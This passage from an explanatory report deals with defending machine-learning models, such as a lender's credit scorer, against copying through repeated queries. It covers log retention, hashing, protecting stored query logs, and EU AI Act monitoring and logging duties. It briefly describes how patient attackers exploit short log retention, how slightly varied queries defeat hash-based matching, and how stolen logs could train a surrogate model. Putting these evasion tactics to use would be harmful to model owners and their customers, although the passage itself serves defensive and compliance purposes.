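An owner can store less than the full text. Anthropic keeps a hash, a short code computed from the earlier messages, instead of the messages to remember which model should continue a conversation. An owner can use hashes to tell that two queries are identical, but changing one character produces an entirely different hash. Hashes therefore can't help an owner find the attackers that the stateful detectors described earlier look for, who change each query slightly.

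Deleting logs early also protects privacy, but it helps patient attackers. If a copier sends 1,000 queries a day for a year and the owner deletes logs after 30 days, an investigator will find only about 8 per cent of them. The owner could keep a count of each account's queries for longer, which would show how many queries the copier sent without revealing what honest customers asked.

A log of queries and answers is also valuable to a thief. A lender that stores a year's 120,000 applications with their scores has over 100 times as many examples as it took to copy the German credit tree. Ordinary applications reveal less about a model than carefully chosen ones, but a thief who stole the log could train a good surrogate without querying the lender's model. If Anthropic's account of SenseTime is right, there is already a market for such records.

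The lender can reduce this risk by storing scores and applications separately, with different staff in charge of each, so that no single stolen file contains both. Encryption also helps. Anthropic, for example, ties encrypted reasoning to the account that created it, so someone who obtains a leaked transcript can read the messages but not the reasoning in the thinking blocks.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

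The joint advisory only recommends monitoring, but the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The phrase "where appropriate" makes it debatable how much monitoring a small lender needs, and the article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate.

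Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor it throughout its lifetime, with effort proportionate to the risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include Article 15, so a provider that watched only for drift would have trouble showing that its system was still secure. Article 19 requires providers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A lender in the EU therefore could not simply delete all its logs after 30 days.

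These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
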